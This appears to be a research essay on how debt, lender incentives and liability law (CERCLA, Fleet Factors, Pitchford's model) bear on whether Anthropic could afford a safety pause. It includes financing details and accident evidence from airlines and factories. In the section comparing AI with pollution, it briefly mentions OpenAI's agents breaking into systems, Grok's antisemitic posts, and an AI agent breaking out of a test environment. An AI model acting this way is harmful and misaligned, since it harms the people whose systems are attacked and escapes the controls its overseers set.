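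Giving up security would expose the banks to losses from accidents. In the earlier example of a company with assets of 150, bank debt of 100 and accident victims owed 60, a bank with security over all the assets collected its full 100. An unsecured bank would share the 150 with the victims in proportion to their claims and collect 93.75. A bank that gave up its security would therefore have more reason to worry about an accident, but it could no longer seize the company's assets to protect itself.

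Anthropic's wish for a good credit rating could discourage it from pausing. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told The Business Times that Anthropic's balance sheet supported an investment-grade rating at current debt levels. He thought the rating agencies' decision would depend on the company's future commitments, its short history and its circular dealings with suppliers. A pause that cut revenue would make those commitments look harder to meet.

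It isn't clear how close Anthropic is to that rating. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a BB+ rating for Anthropic's bonds, one step below investment grade. But The Business Times reported in the same period that none of the three agencies had published a rating. The BB+ rating may instead apply to the debt from one chip deal.

### Who watches when Broadcom guarantees the debt?

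Anthropic gets many of its chips through special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), which borrow money, buy chips and networking equipment from the chip designer Broadcom, and lease them to Anthropic. Apollo and Blackstone agreed to finance the first deal, called Big Sky, for $35 billion. On October 26, Broadcom announced a second deal, for $63 billion, with deliveries starting in 2027.

The $63 billion deal has two classes of lender. If the SPV has to sell the chips, first-lien lenders collect first and second-lien lenders collect from whatever remains. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, wrote that Broadcom would absorb losses on the deal if Anthropic defaulted. The Business Times reported in more detail that Broadcom's promise covers only the first-lien lenders. Broadcom agreed to cover falls in the equipment's value up to the amount of the first-lien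 debt, which the companies did not disclose.

Suppose an SPV buys chips for 100, funded by 70 of first-lien debt and 30 of second-lien debt. Anthropic defaults before the SPV has repaid any of the debt, and the chips sell for 40. The first-lien lenders take the 40, and Broadcom pays them the remaining 30. The second-lien lenders lose everything. If the chips sell for 80 instead, Broadcom pays nothing and the second-lien lenders recover 10.

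The first-lien lenders lose money only if Anthropic defaults, the chips sell badly and Broadcom can't pay. They therefore have very little reason to ask how Anthropic tests its models, though they have good reason to study Broadcom's accounts.

Broadcom has taken over their risk, so it should be the one monitoring Anthropic. It has a lot to lose if Anthropic defaults, but it also profits from selling the chips. Suppose the chips in the example cost Broadcom 50 to make. It earns 50 on the sale and pays 30 if Anthropic defaults and the chips fetch 40, so it still gains 20. Such a guarantor would sell to a customer that an independent insurer might turn away. Shavell's insurer could tie its premium to a company's conduct, but Broadcom collects its reward when it sells the chips and can't charge more for the guarantee later if Anthropic becomes less careful.

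Broadcom could still use future sales as leverage, but it would risk losing a lot of business. Anthropic should become its largest computing customer in 2027, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 financial year and twice that in 2028, so it might worry more about a pause than a rushed release. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier created potential conflicts of interest that could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

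Lenders normally get detailed information about a borrower's finances, and those without a guarantee have more reason to examine it closely. Around the time Anthropic first submitted its S-1 confidentially, in June 2026, bankers were offering investors $4.6 billion of notes without Broadcom's guarantee, apparently as part of Big Sky. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some of these investors said they had not received a detailed look at Anthropic's finances, and that some declined to lend for that reason.

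This is a rare public case of lenders refusing credit to an AI developer because of its conduct towards them. However, they objected to the lack of financial accounts rather than safety tests, and Big Sky still raised its $35 billion. If the notes were part of that deal, they made up about 13% of it, so the investors with most reason to investigate supplied little of the money. The public learned far more about Anthropic's finances and risks a few months later, because securities law required Anthropic to disclose them before selling shares.

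### Notes that pay the rent

Broadcom also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, described the contract, which took effect on March 31, 2026. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of those fees, but it will not lend cash. Interest on the notes adds to the debt each quarter.

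The notes could help Anthropic through a pause. Business Standard reported that they could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion Anthropic has committed to a five-year chip lease. If a delayed release left Anthropic short of revenue, it could pay Broadcom in notes and keep its cash for salaries and other suppliers.

The notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic covered $10 billion of rent with these notes, after three years it would owe about $13.1 billion at the lower rate and $14.7 billion at the higher one. The extra $1.6 billion would be a substantial cost, but a company with more than $130 billion could afford it.

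If a revenue shortfall can start a Breach Period, a safety pause could trigger the higher rate. A pause could also put Google's funding at risk, because Google can make $30 billion of its money for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copies, so outsiders can't work out how long a pause would have to last before Google could withhold the money. Unless these contracts make an exception for safety, a revenue shortfall caused by a pause would count like any other.

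Losing Google's $30 billion would not by itself prevent a pause. The money equals about five months of Anthropic's commitments for the year from October 2026, and the $131.9 billion Anthropic already holds does not depend on it. But Google could withdraw the money just when Anthropic was receiving less from customers. Google also develops competing models and sells Anthropic computing, so it might have its own reasons to insist on the target or to overlook it.

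Amazon's funding for Anthropic depends partly on how much computing capacity arrives. This could discourage Anthropic from taking a different precaution, slowing down by delaying the delivery of new chips.

A default would be much more dangerous than a higher interest rate. Anthropic warned in a draft prospectus that certain failures to pay or to meet other terms could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due at once and limit its use of the $42 billion of notes to pay them. If half of the $125.2 billion lease fell due, Anthropic would owe $62.6 billion, nearly half of its cash. It has put money into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more in some circumstances.

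Delaying a model would not in itself make Anthropic miss a payment, so a short pause should not cause this kind of default. A long pause is dangerous because, as its cash runs out, Anthropic might no longer be able to pay with the notes and might face a much larger bill, both within a short time.

### Lenders who share the gains

Several of Anthropic's largest financiers stand to share in its gains, so the argument that lenders prefer caution, which assumes they get no such share, does not apply to them. Amazon's $6.2 billion of notes convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom's notes may too. The Business Times reported that Anthropic can choose to issue another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

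A lender with convertible notes can take repayment if the company does poorly and shares if it does well. The shares that Anthropic's noteholders can take are now worth far more than their loans. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments, which was a gain for their holders.

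The right to convert a loan into shares can make a lender oppose a pause it would otherwise prefer. In the earlier release example, an ordinary lender owed 100 preferred the pause by 0.1 if the developer would be worth 120 while it waited. If the lender can swap its loan for 70% of the company, it still gets 100 from the pause, since 70% of 120 is only 84. But it expects 104.9 from the release (a 99.9% chance of 70% of 150), so it favors release by 4.9.

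Ordinary lenders would not necessarily protect the public against the worst outcomes either. thezvi put the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5%, which he thought was fair but much less attractive than the shares. He pointed out that the bonds and the shares would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

### Paying for computers that sit idle

Anthropic would still owe most of its commitments if it needed less computing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Reuters examined an earlier total of $518 billion and found that about 80% of it either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. The share may differ for the newer total of $895.4 billion. Anthropic has promised about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's.

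Some contracts are more flexible. Starting in 2027, Anthropic can leave its SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice, as *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch) notes in The New York Times' count of the commitments. Leaving would save up to $15 billion a year at the current rent.

Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If rivals released better models during a pause, Anthropic could lose income within weeks and still owe payments for computers into the 2030s.

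Anthropic's most flexible computing is also its most expensive. In the third quarter it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion under short-term commitments that cost significantly more than long ones. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss. Computing took 58% of revenue, up from 48%. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper, longer contracts, Dina reported, which should please lenders because it will improve profits. But Anthropic can let a short contract lapse during a pause, which it can't do with a ten-year one.

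### The arithmetic of a pause

Of the $895.4 billion, Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its cash and short-term investments of $131.9 billion are 1.9 times that amount. Adding the unused $15 billion bank line brings the total to $146.9 billion, or 2.1 times the amount due. But banks normally refuse new draws from a borrower in default, so the bank line would be more dependable at the start of a pause than at the end.

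Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that pace, which would almost cover the year's commitments. Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills, which came to about $4.5 billion in the quarter, or $18 billion a year, excluding computing, stock awards and a non-cash charge for donations.

The table starts from the $131.9 billion and subtracts the commitments and these other costs. It uses an average for the second year because Anthropic gave only a total of $447.5 billion due by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first $69.8 billion leaves $377.7 billion over three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year.

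| Revenue during the pause | Cash after one year | Cash after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged at $67.8 billion a year | $112 billion | $46 billion |
| Down by half | $78 billion | $22 billion short |
| None | $44 billion | $90 billion short |

Anthropic could therefore sell nothing for a year and still pay what it owes, which few companies could do. A safety pause would not normally stop all sales, because a developer that delays one model can keep selling its others.

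The second year is harder, because Anthropic would spend $66 billion more than it received even if its revenue held steady. It has signed contracts that make sense only if its sales grow quickly, and it would need roughly twice its current revenue to cover an average year's commitments and other costs. Even a pause that only stopped growth would therefore eventually cause financial trouble. The second-year figures are probably too pessimistic, though, because the payments may well start below the average and rise later.

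Other money could improve these results. The Broadcom notes could replace up to $42 billion of cash rent, if Anthropic remained eligible to use them. Selling shares to the public would also raise money. The November amendment gave no price or number of shares, but The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) says Anthropic seeks a $1.5 trillion valuation. At that valuation, every 1% of the company sold would raise about $15 billion before fees, enough to pay for 11 weeks of the first year's commitments. Anthropic receives nothing for shares that existing owners sell. If it raised $86 billion, as SpaceX did, it would have $218 billion, or 3.1 times those commitments.

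The table leaves out some costs. Anthropic estimated that it might have to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that don't fix an amount, and it excluded these payments from the $895.4 billion. The table also doesn't account for rent coming due early after a default, or for legal claims if the safety problem has already hurt someone.

How much revenue Anthropic would lose depends on what it pauses. If it stopped training a new model, it could use those chips to serve customers, since it manages its chips as a single pool and assigns them where they are most productive. It might also drop some of the expensive short-term capacity. Delaying the release of a finished model would save less, because Anthropic would already have paid to train it. Withdrawing a model that customers rely on would cost the most, and might also be the most urgent.

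Recent results give a rough idea of what happens when Anthropic falls behind. thezvi thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because users disliked several of its models. The weaker products slowed its growth, but revenue still rose 47% from the previous quarter. However, Anthropic was releasing new models throughout, which it would not do in a full pause.

### Do the fixed payments press for release?

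Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue. It called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). Together with the commitments, this is the strongest argument that Anthropic's contracts encourage risk, because the company has to keep growing to pay its bills and needs new models to grow. A manager who finds a possible flaw in a finished model might know that the next year's rent depends on releasing it.

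The payments may also limit spending on safety even before Anthropic considers a pause. The company described safety work as "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety. Earlier in September, it reported that about 6% of the computing it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. It could raise that share without owing more rent by moving chips from other research. That would slow progress on new models, which matters more to a company whose commitments assume rapid growth.

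However, Anthropic has raised more money than it needs in the short run, so it does not have to release a model to survive. The reserve also gives it more of its own money to lose in an accident. In 2025, Trout doubted that Anthropic could pay a $20 billion judgment. Its cash would now cover that more than six times over, though much of the money will go to suppliers if no accident happens first.

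For 2026 and most of 2027, the reserve seems more important than the payments. Anthropic could afford to delay a model for several months without help from lenders, and the banks could do little to prevent the delay. This may change around 2028 if the payments grow faster than revenue. Anthropic would then have less cash in reserve and would have to ask suppliers and lenders for more time or more money to pause.

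Anthropic might not pause even if it could afford to. OpenAI was losing money when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, while Anthropic, which was better funded, released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month.

### What Anthropic has said about slowing down

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow frontier AI development. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* ("Anthropic's prospectus contains both risks and demands for new models"), Anthropic said the call applied to models that could fully automate AI research, not those available at the time. Anthropic expected that developers could soon train such models and thought existing safeguards would not be enough for them.

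In the November amendment, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo reported. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. If Anthropic decided to slow down in 2027 as a result, its reserve would still be large.

According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the other measures to apply to the whole industry. thezvi also read the S-1 as saying that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic would lose to rivals if it failed at this. On that account, competition is a bigger obstacle to a pause than debt. The two are connected, because losing customers to rivals is the most likely way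 for Anthropic to fall behind on its payments.

Anthropic's legal structure would help its leaders resist shareholders who opposed a pause. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters after the share sale. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, generally has the right to elect most of the board.

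None of this reduces what Anthropic owes. The directors can ask shareholders to accept less for the public's sake, but suppliers and lenders have contracts for fixed amounts. If Anthropic missed a rent payment because it had paused to protect the public, its mission would not by itself excuse the missed payment.

An industry-wide slowdown of the kind Anthropic prefers would both help and hurt its creditors. Customers would have fewer reasons to leave, because rivals would not be releasing much better models either, so Anthropic's revenue would hold up better than in a pause it took alone. But if Anthropic still failed to pay, the chips would be harder to rent or sell. In the earlier example, they fetched 40 and Broadcom paid the first-lien lenders 30. If weak demand everywhere meant they fetched only 10, Broadcom would have to pay 60, perhaps while its sales to other AI developers were also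 falling.

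## Lender liability for pollution in the United States

None of the loans described so far would make a lender compensate people harmed by an AI system. But in the early 1990s, lenders to some American factories risked having to pay for their borrowers' pollution. Congress reduced that risk in 1996, which allowed an economist to compare how factories behaved before and after the change.

### The Superfund law

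In 1980, Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund) after chemicals seeped out of an old industrial dump at Love Canal in New York. The law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a contaminated site and recover the cost from the site's present and past owners and operators, and from companies that transported the waste there or arranged for its disposal.

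Liability under CERCLA is strict, so a company may have to pay even if it followed every rule. It is also usually joint and several, meaning the EPA can collect the whole cost from a company that caused only a little of the pollution. Cleanup costs have no cap and averaged $25 million to $30 million per site in 1995, according to *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021).

A bank that holds a factory as collateral might count as one of the factory's owners. CERCLA therefore exempts lenders that hold evidence of ownership mainly to protect their security interest and do so "without participating in the management" of the site. Congress did not define participation, and courts disagreed about it. *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1995) reviews the main cases. In 1985 a court refused to exempt Mellon Bank, whose staff had regularly visited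 a borrower's site and set up a reporting system, but exempted a bank that had foreclosed and held the title for four months. The next year another court held a bank liable because it had foreclosed on a farm used as a waste dump and kept it for nearly four years.

### Fleet Factors and the 1996 statute

In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Fleet Factors, which had lent money to a cloth printing company. The court, the 11th Circuit, covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. It held that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's finances to influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste, even if the lender had made no decisions about waste.

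After the printing company failed, Fleet approved shipments, set prices, decided when to lay off workers and controlled access to the site. This went much further than the "capacity to influence" that the test required, but the test alarmed other lenders because ordinary loan covenants also give a lender influence.

The judges expected the ruling to make lenders inspect borrowers' waste systems before lending, charge more if those systems were poor, and insist on improvements. But *Managing Lender Liability* (Leas and Hannaman, 2025) quotes a prediction that banks would instead lend less, even to borrowers with no obvious environmental problems, and would avoid helping companies in financial trouble.

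Another appeals court decided the same year that a lender lost its exemption only if it did some actual managing. The EPA tried to settle the matter with a rule in 1992, but a court struck the rule down in 1994 because Congress had not given the agency the power to issue it. Congress then put essentially the same protections into a statute, according to Riker Danzig's *Federal Environmental Law Amended to Codify Lender Protections* (2016).

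Under the 1996 statute, a lender is not liable merely because it could influence a borrower. It becomes liable if it takes charge of the borrower's environmental compliance or runs the site as a manager would. It can demand environmental covenants, inspect the site and require a cleanup without losing its protection. Lenders therefore no longer had to avoid all involvement in how a borrower handled its waste, but they also had less to lose if the borrower handled it badly.

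### Why full liability can cause more accidents

Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, showed that giving lenders more to lose could make their borrowers less careful, contrary to what the Fleet Factors judges assumed. In the model, an owner borrows money and then chooses how careful to be, which the lender cannot see. Lenders compete, so the repayment just covers their expected costs.

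Suppose the owner borrows 100 to set up a company that will be worth 150. She also has savings of 20, which nobody else can claim unless she pledges them. There is a 10% chance of an accident that would leave the company undamaged but do 400 of harm to other people. Spending 3 on precautions would cut that chance to 5%. The precautions are worth buying because they prevent expected harm of 20. But on average they save the owner only 5% of what she would lose in an accident, so she will buy them only if she would lose more than 60.

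If the lender has no liability, it collects its 100 after an accident and the victims take the remaining 50. The owner loses 50, which is too little to make her careful.

If the law instead makes the lender pay victims up to 70, the lender asks the owner to pledge her savings, and she agrees to avoid a higher interest rate. After an accident, the lender would take the company and the savings, worth 170 together, pay the victims 70 and keep 100. It never loses money, so it charges nothing extra. An accident would now cost the owner 70, so she buys the precautions.

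If the lender has to pay the full 400, it would lose 330 in an accident even after taking everything the owner has. It can recover this only by charging more when no accident happens. Even if it expected her to be careful, it would need a repayment of 117.4, which would leave her with 52.6 to lose in an accident. That is less than 60, so she would not be careful. The lender expects this and asks for 136.7, which leaves her with even less to lose.

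| Lender's liability | Repayment if no accident | Owner's loss in an accident | Chance of accident | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 | 10% | 50 |
| Partial | 100 | 70 | 5% | 70 |
| Full | 136.7 | 33.3 | 10% | 400 |

More liability helps as long as it puts more of the owner's wealth at risk. Beyond that point the lender bears the extra cost and recovers it from the owner's profits in good times, so the owner has less reason to protect those profits. A minimum equity requirement can work as well as partial liability. If the owner had to put her 20 into the company, she would again have 70 to lose.

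Full liability compensates victims best, which is a strong argument for it when money can repair the harm. Money could not repair the harm from a catastrophe that killed many people, so the accident rate would matter much more in that case.

### What the lender can observe

Boyer and Laffont developed a competing model at about the same time. They first circulated it in 1994 as *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* and published it in 1997. In the model, a company needs money in two periods and can take precautions in the first to prevent a disaster in the second. The best liability rule depends on how much the bank knows.

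If the lender can see both the company's profits and its precautions, full liability leads to the right amount of lending and care. In the example above, a lender that could watch the owner would make precautions a condition of the loan. The precautions would cost 3 and save the lender 20 on average, so the repayment would fall from 136.7 to 117.4.

If the bank can see the firm's precautions but not its profits, full liability makes the bank lend too little. The owner can keep some of the profit, so the bank turns down some projects that would benefit society but not the bank. Partial liability brings the bank's choice of projects closer to what is best for society.

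If the bank can see the profits but not the precautions, as in Pitchford's model, it cannot threaten the owner with a penalty for an accident, because the accident would bankrupt her anyway. It has to reward her for avoiding one by letting her keep more of the profit. Boyer and Laffont found that even full liability would not make banks offer such rewards as often as they should. For less profitable projects, enough liability to do so would stop the bank from lending at all, so Boyer and Laffont suggested combining partial liability with a subsidy to the lender.

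They also objected that Pitchford treated the owner's wealth as fixed, even though a lender facing liability could look for a richer owner. A rule that limits liability to the owner's wealth could draw poor owners into dangerous industries.

Other economists questioned Pitchford's assumption that competition eliminates lenders' profits. A lender with bargaining power can afford to reward a careful borrower with easier terms. Lewis and Sappington pointed out in 2001 that lenders can also treat small accidents as warnings of large ones. According to Bellon, a lender can then penalize the borrower for small spills, if the borrower cannot hide them and the same precautions prevent both small spills and disasters. In his reply, Pitchford (2001) accepted that lenders' bargaining power reduces the effect he had found.

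### What factories did when their lenders became safer

Before 1996, the Fleet Factors decision left lenders to factories in the 11th Circuit more exposed to cleanup costs than lenders elsewhere. The 1996 statute largely removed that difference. Bellon compared the change at 250 factories in the circuit with the change at factories elsewhere in the country, using data on 3,400 factories in all from 1992 to 1999.

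After the statute, on-site pollution of the kind covered by CERCLA rose by about 13% at the 11th Circuit factories compared with the others. Their chance of breaking hazardous waste rules in a given year rose by 2.5 percentage points, against an average of 11.9% for the whole sample. Bellon's 2021 paper also found that they made 37% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. A revised version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), reports a 14.7% fall in investment in pollution reduction, so the size of this effect is less certain than its direction.

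Higher production does not explain the increase in pollution, because the factories' output did not change detectably. Air pollution, which CERCLA's cleanup rules did not cover in the same way, also did not change detectably. Employment rose by about 2%. The increase in pollution was larger at companies with heavy debts, at companies closer to bankruptcy and for chemicals that cause cancer, which are the cases in which lenders had the most influence or the most to lose.

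The results suggest that Fleet Factors had led lenders to push for cleaner factories, as the judges had hoped. Production did not grow when the liability ended, which is evidence against the fear that liability would make it much harder for industry to borrow.

Bellon's results do not refute Pitchford, however. Under Fleet Factors, lenders faced an uncertain chance of paying, and only if they were involved in certain ways, which is closer to partial than full liability. Bellon also measured routine pollution, which makes a cleanup more likely, whereas Pitchford modeled rare disasters. All the affected factories were in one region, so another local change after 1996 could have contributed to the results, although Bellon found no unusual change in those states' taxes, economies or public finances that would explain them.

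On how lenders changed the factories' behavior, the 2026 version reports that lenders with more liability charged more and may have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans. Charging more may not be enough on its own. *Priced Only When It Hurts* (Ongena, Qui and colleagues, 2026) found that banks largely ignored pollution risk until regulators began testing whether the banks had enough capital to survive a crisis. The banks then raised polluters' interest rates by about as much as a credit downgrade of one or two steps would, but the polluters did not cut their emissions. An AI developer might likewise pay a higher rate without changing its behavior.

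### Parent companies and subsidiaries

Some appeals courts once made a parent company pay to clean up a failed subsidiary's site if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited this to parents that had directly operated the polluting site.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared plants in circuits where the ruling gave parent companies more protection with plants in circuits that already had a narrow rule. Ground pollution at the affected plants rose by 5% to 9% over the five years after the ruling.

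An earlier version of the paper gives more detail. The sample included 6,953 parent companies, and the comparison controlled for differences between them, so bad management at some parents could not easily explain the result. Plants made 15% to 17% fewer production changes that reduce pollution, while Akey and Appel found no change in output. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, which is consistent with the judgment-proof problem. Shares in the parents with relatively high exposure gained about 1% around the court hearing, so investors seem to have valued the protection.

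This is most relevant to companies such as SpaceX that hold an AI developer in a subsidiary. If victims can reach only xAI's assets, SpaceX has less reason to pay for safety at xAI than if they could also reach its rockets and satellites. The incentive is the same as for pollution, though the pollution percentages do not carry over to AI. By analogy with Bestfoods, SpaceX would be more exposed to liability if its own staff ran xAI's models than if it only owned the shares.

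SPVs that own chips reverse this structure, because the developer keeps the risky activity and the SPV holds the valuable asset. Akey and Appel did not study this arrangement, and its effect depends on how much the SPV has borrowed. Suppose the SPV owns chips worth 90 and owes 70 on them. If the developer owned the same chips and owed the same secured debt, the lender would still collect its 70 before the victims were paid, so the SPV keeps only 20 out of the victims' reach. When an SPV borrows nearly the whole cost of the chips, moving them to it does little to make the developer more judgment-proof.

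### How far the comparison with AI holds

A lender could measure a factory's pollution and might end up owning the polluted land, and a statute made polluters pay. Lending to AI developers differs in all three respects.

American factories above a certain size report their yearly releases of each listed chemical, and a bank can pay for a soil test. Some harm from AI can be counted too, such as Grok's antisemitic posts or the systems that OpenAI's agents broke into. The chance of a disaster that has never happened is much harder to estimate. Developers have relevant evidence, such as OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, but lenders do not get these results under the known loan terms. An AI lender is therefore more like the lender in Pitchford's model than a bank that can inspect a factory.

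AI lenders could still learn from small incidents, as Lewis and Sappington proposed, because some become public. This works only if the precautions that prevent small incidents also prevent large accidents. A filter that stops a chatbot from praising Hitler may do nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment.

The collateral differs even more. Contamination lowers the value of land, and a bank that forecloses may have to deal with it, so banks have a reason to test the soil before they lend. A lender that repossesses AI chips does not take on the harm caused by the previous user's model, and another customer can use the chips normally. Model weights are closer to polluted land. If a lender seized a dangerous model and sold access to it, the lender would be supplying the dangerous product. Lenders with a claim on a developer's intellectual property might therefore have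 a reason to ask about safety, but this risk would not concern lenders whose only security is hardware.

CERCLA itself does not cover harm from AI models. Liability under it requires a hazardous substance at a facility, a release or threatened release, and cleanup costs, according to the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020). It might cover chemicals that leaked from a data center's batteries, but not a cyberattack by an AI agent.

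### Could an AI developer's lender be liable today?

The most plausible route to lender liability is the general legal principles that apply to anyone who helps or directs a wrongdoer. In *O'Neil v. Q.L.C.R.I.* (1990), a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that a lender could be liable for aiding and abetting a violation of the Clean Water Act if it had enough involvement with, and control over, the polluter. *Environmental Management and the Financial Community* lists this as a danger for lenders separate from CERCLA.

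A similar claim against an AI lender would require that the developer had broken the law and that the lender was closely involved in the developer's conduct. It is uncertain how far courts would extend the reasoning to AI. A bank that only collects interest and checks a developer's accounts would probably not be liable. A lender that took control after a default and ordered the release of a model might be, and it could also face claims for its own negligence.

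These principles give lenders a reason to stay out of safety decisions, and critics of Fleet Factors made the same complaint. The 1996 statute addressed it by allowing covenants and inspections, but it also reduced lenders' liability. A law for AI could instead protect lenders that inspect and advise, while making them pay a fixed share of the cost of any harm whether or not they had been involved, so that they would gain nothing by staying ignorant.

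The amount of liability would be difficult to set. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to release a system, a lender owed 100 would oppose the release only if it had to pay more than 4,900 after a disaster. A lender with total assets of 2,000 could not pay that much, so liability would not lead it to oppose the release. Boyer and Laffont's argument for full liability assumes a lender that can pay the whole bill, and no bank could do so for harm in the trillions. Liability could also drive banks out of AI lending and leave it to funds with fewer assets to lose. Boyer and Laffont describe a model by Boyd and Ingberman in which manufacturers with few assets end up dealing with retailers that also have few, because neither could pay for an accident.

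Canadian courts used a milder remedy. In 1991, an appeals court required the receiver of a bankrupt oil company to pay for sealing its wells before secured lenders were repaid. Ranking people harmed by AI ahead of lenders in the same way would give lenders some reason to care about moderate accidents but, as in the earlier examples, not about a disaster that leaves the developer worthless.

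## Debt, covenant breaches and accidents at airlines and manufacturers

American factories seem to have polluted less while their lenders risked paying for the cleanup. Most lenders carry no such liability and can lose only their loan if a borrower has an accident. Research on airlines, factories and other workplaces mostly suggests that companies with more debt have more accidents, so the risk of losing a loan does not seem to be enough to make lenders insist on care. Lenders do clearly restrain a borrower's investment when the borrower gets into financial trouble.

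### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a good place to look for a link between finances and safety because crashes are hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) covers 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compares each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). It adjusts for differences in flight length, experience, foreign routes and the hard flying conditions in Alaska.

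An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the sample, could expect 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise because the average airline had little more than one accident a year. But the effect became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. That makes it harder to attribute the link to some airlines having better managers, who improve both profits and safety.

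The link was strongest at small airlines, where one extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear effect at the largest airlines. She suggested that they may find it easier to raise money, or that regulators may watch them more closely. Incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, showed a similar pattern, except that large airlines reported more of them when profits were higher. Airlines have some discretion over what they report as an incident, so the profitable ones may have reported more of their incidents rather than had more.

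The relationship between profitability and accidents may not be linear either. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes research by Madsen on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. He found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. This suggests that accidents are most likely at airlines close to their targets, where a small saving on maintenance could determine whether they meet them. Madsen doubted that managers consciously trade safety for profit.

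Neither result is directly about debt. Rose's main measure excludes interest, and the results were mixed when she added a measure of how easily airlines could cover their interest.

### Debt and workplace injuries

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) provides the best evidence on debt itself. It matches injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to the accounts of 2,251 companies, giving 43,721 yearly records of individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009. Its main tests compare the same workplace in different years, so factories that were always dangerous and always had indebted owners could not create a link between debt and injuries.

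When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces rose by 5.6% the next year. Injuries that made a worker miss at least a day of work rose by 6.5%. In industries that use a lot of buildings and machinery, total injuries rose by 7.7%. These effects are modest, but larger than existing estimates of how much a union, or a safety inspection that ends in a fine, reduces injuries.

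The timing suggests debt came first. Injuries were related to a company's debt in the previous two years but not to its debt in later years. If the cost of accidents had forced companies to borrow, injuries might have been related to later debt too. Still, Cohn and Wardlaw did not consider this strong evidence that debt causes injuries, because a company might borrow and become more dangerous for the same reason, such as a change in how it was run.

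Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008, credit markets froze, which hurt companies that had a lot of debt due then. And rising oil prices gave oil producers more cash for their other businesses, such as chemical plants. Cohn and Wardlaw examined injuries at those businesses separately.

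| Event | Companies affected | Measured change in injury rate | Change implied by a one-standard-deviation shift in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | Those with foreign profits | 2.4% lower | 8.7% lower |
| Credit freeze | Those with the most debt due within a year | 2.8% higher | 11.9% higher |
| Oil price changes | Oil producers, at their other sites | 2.2% lower for each doubling of the price | 8.4% lower |

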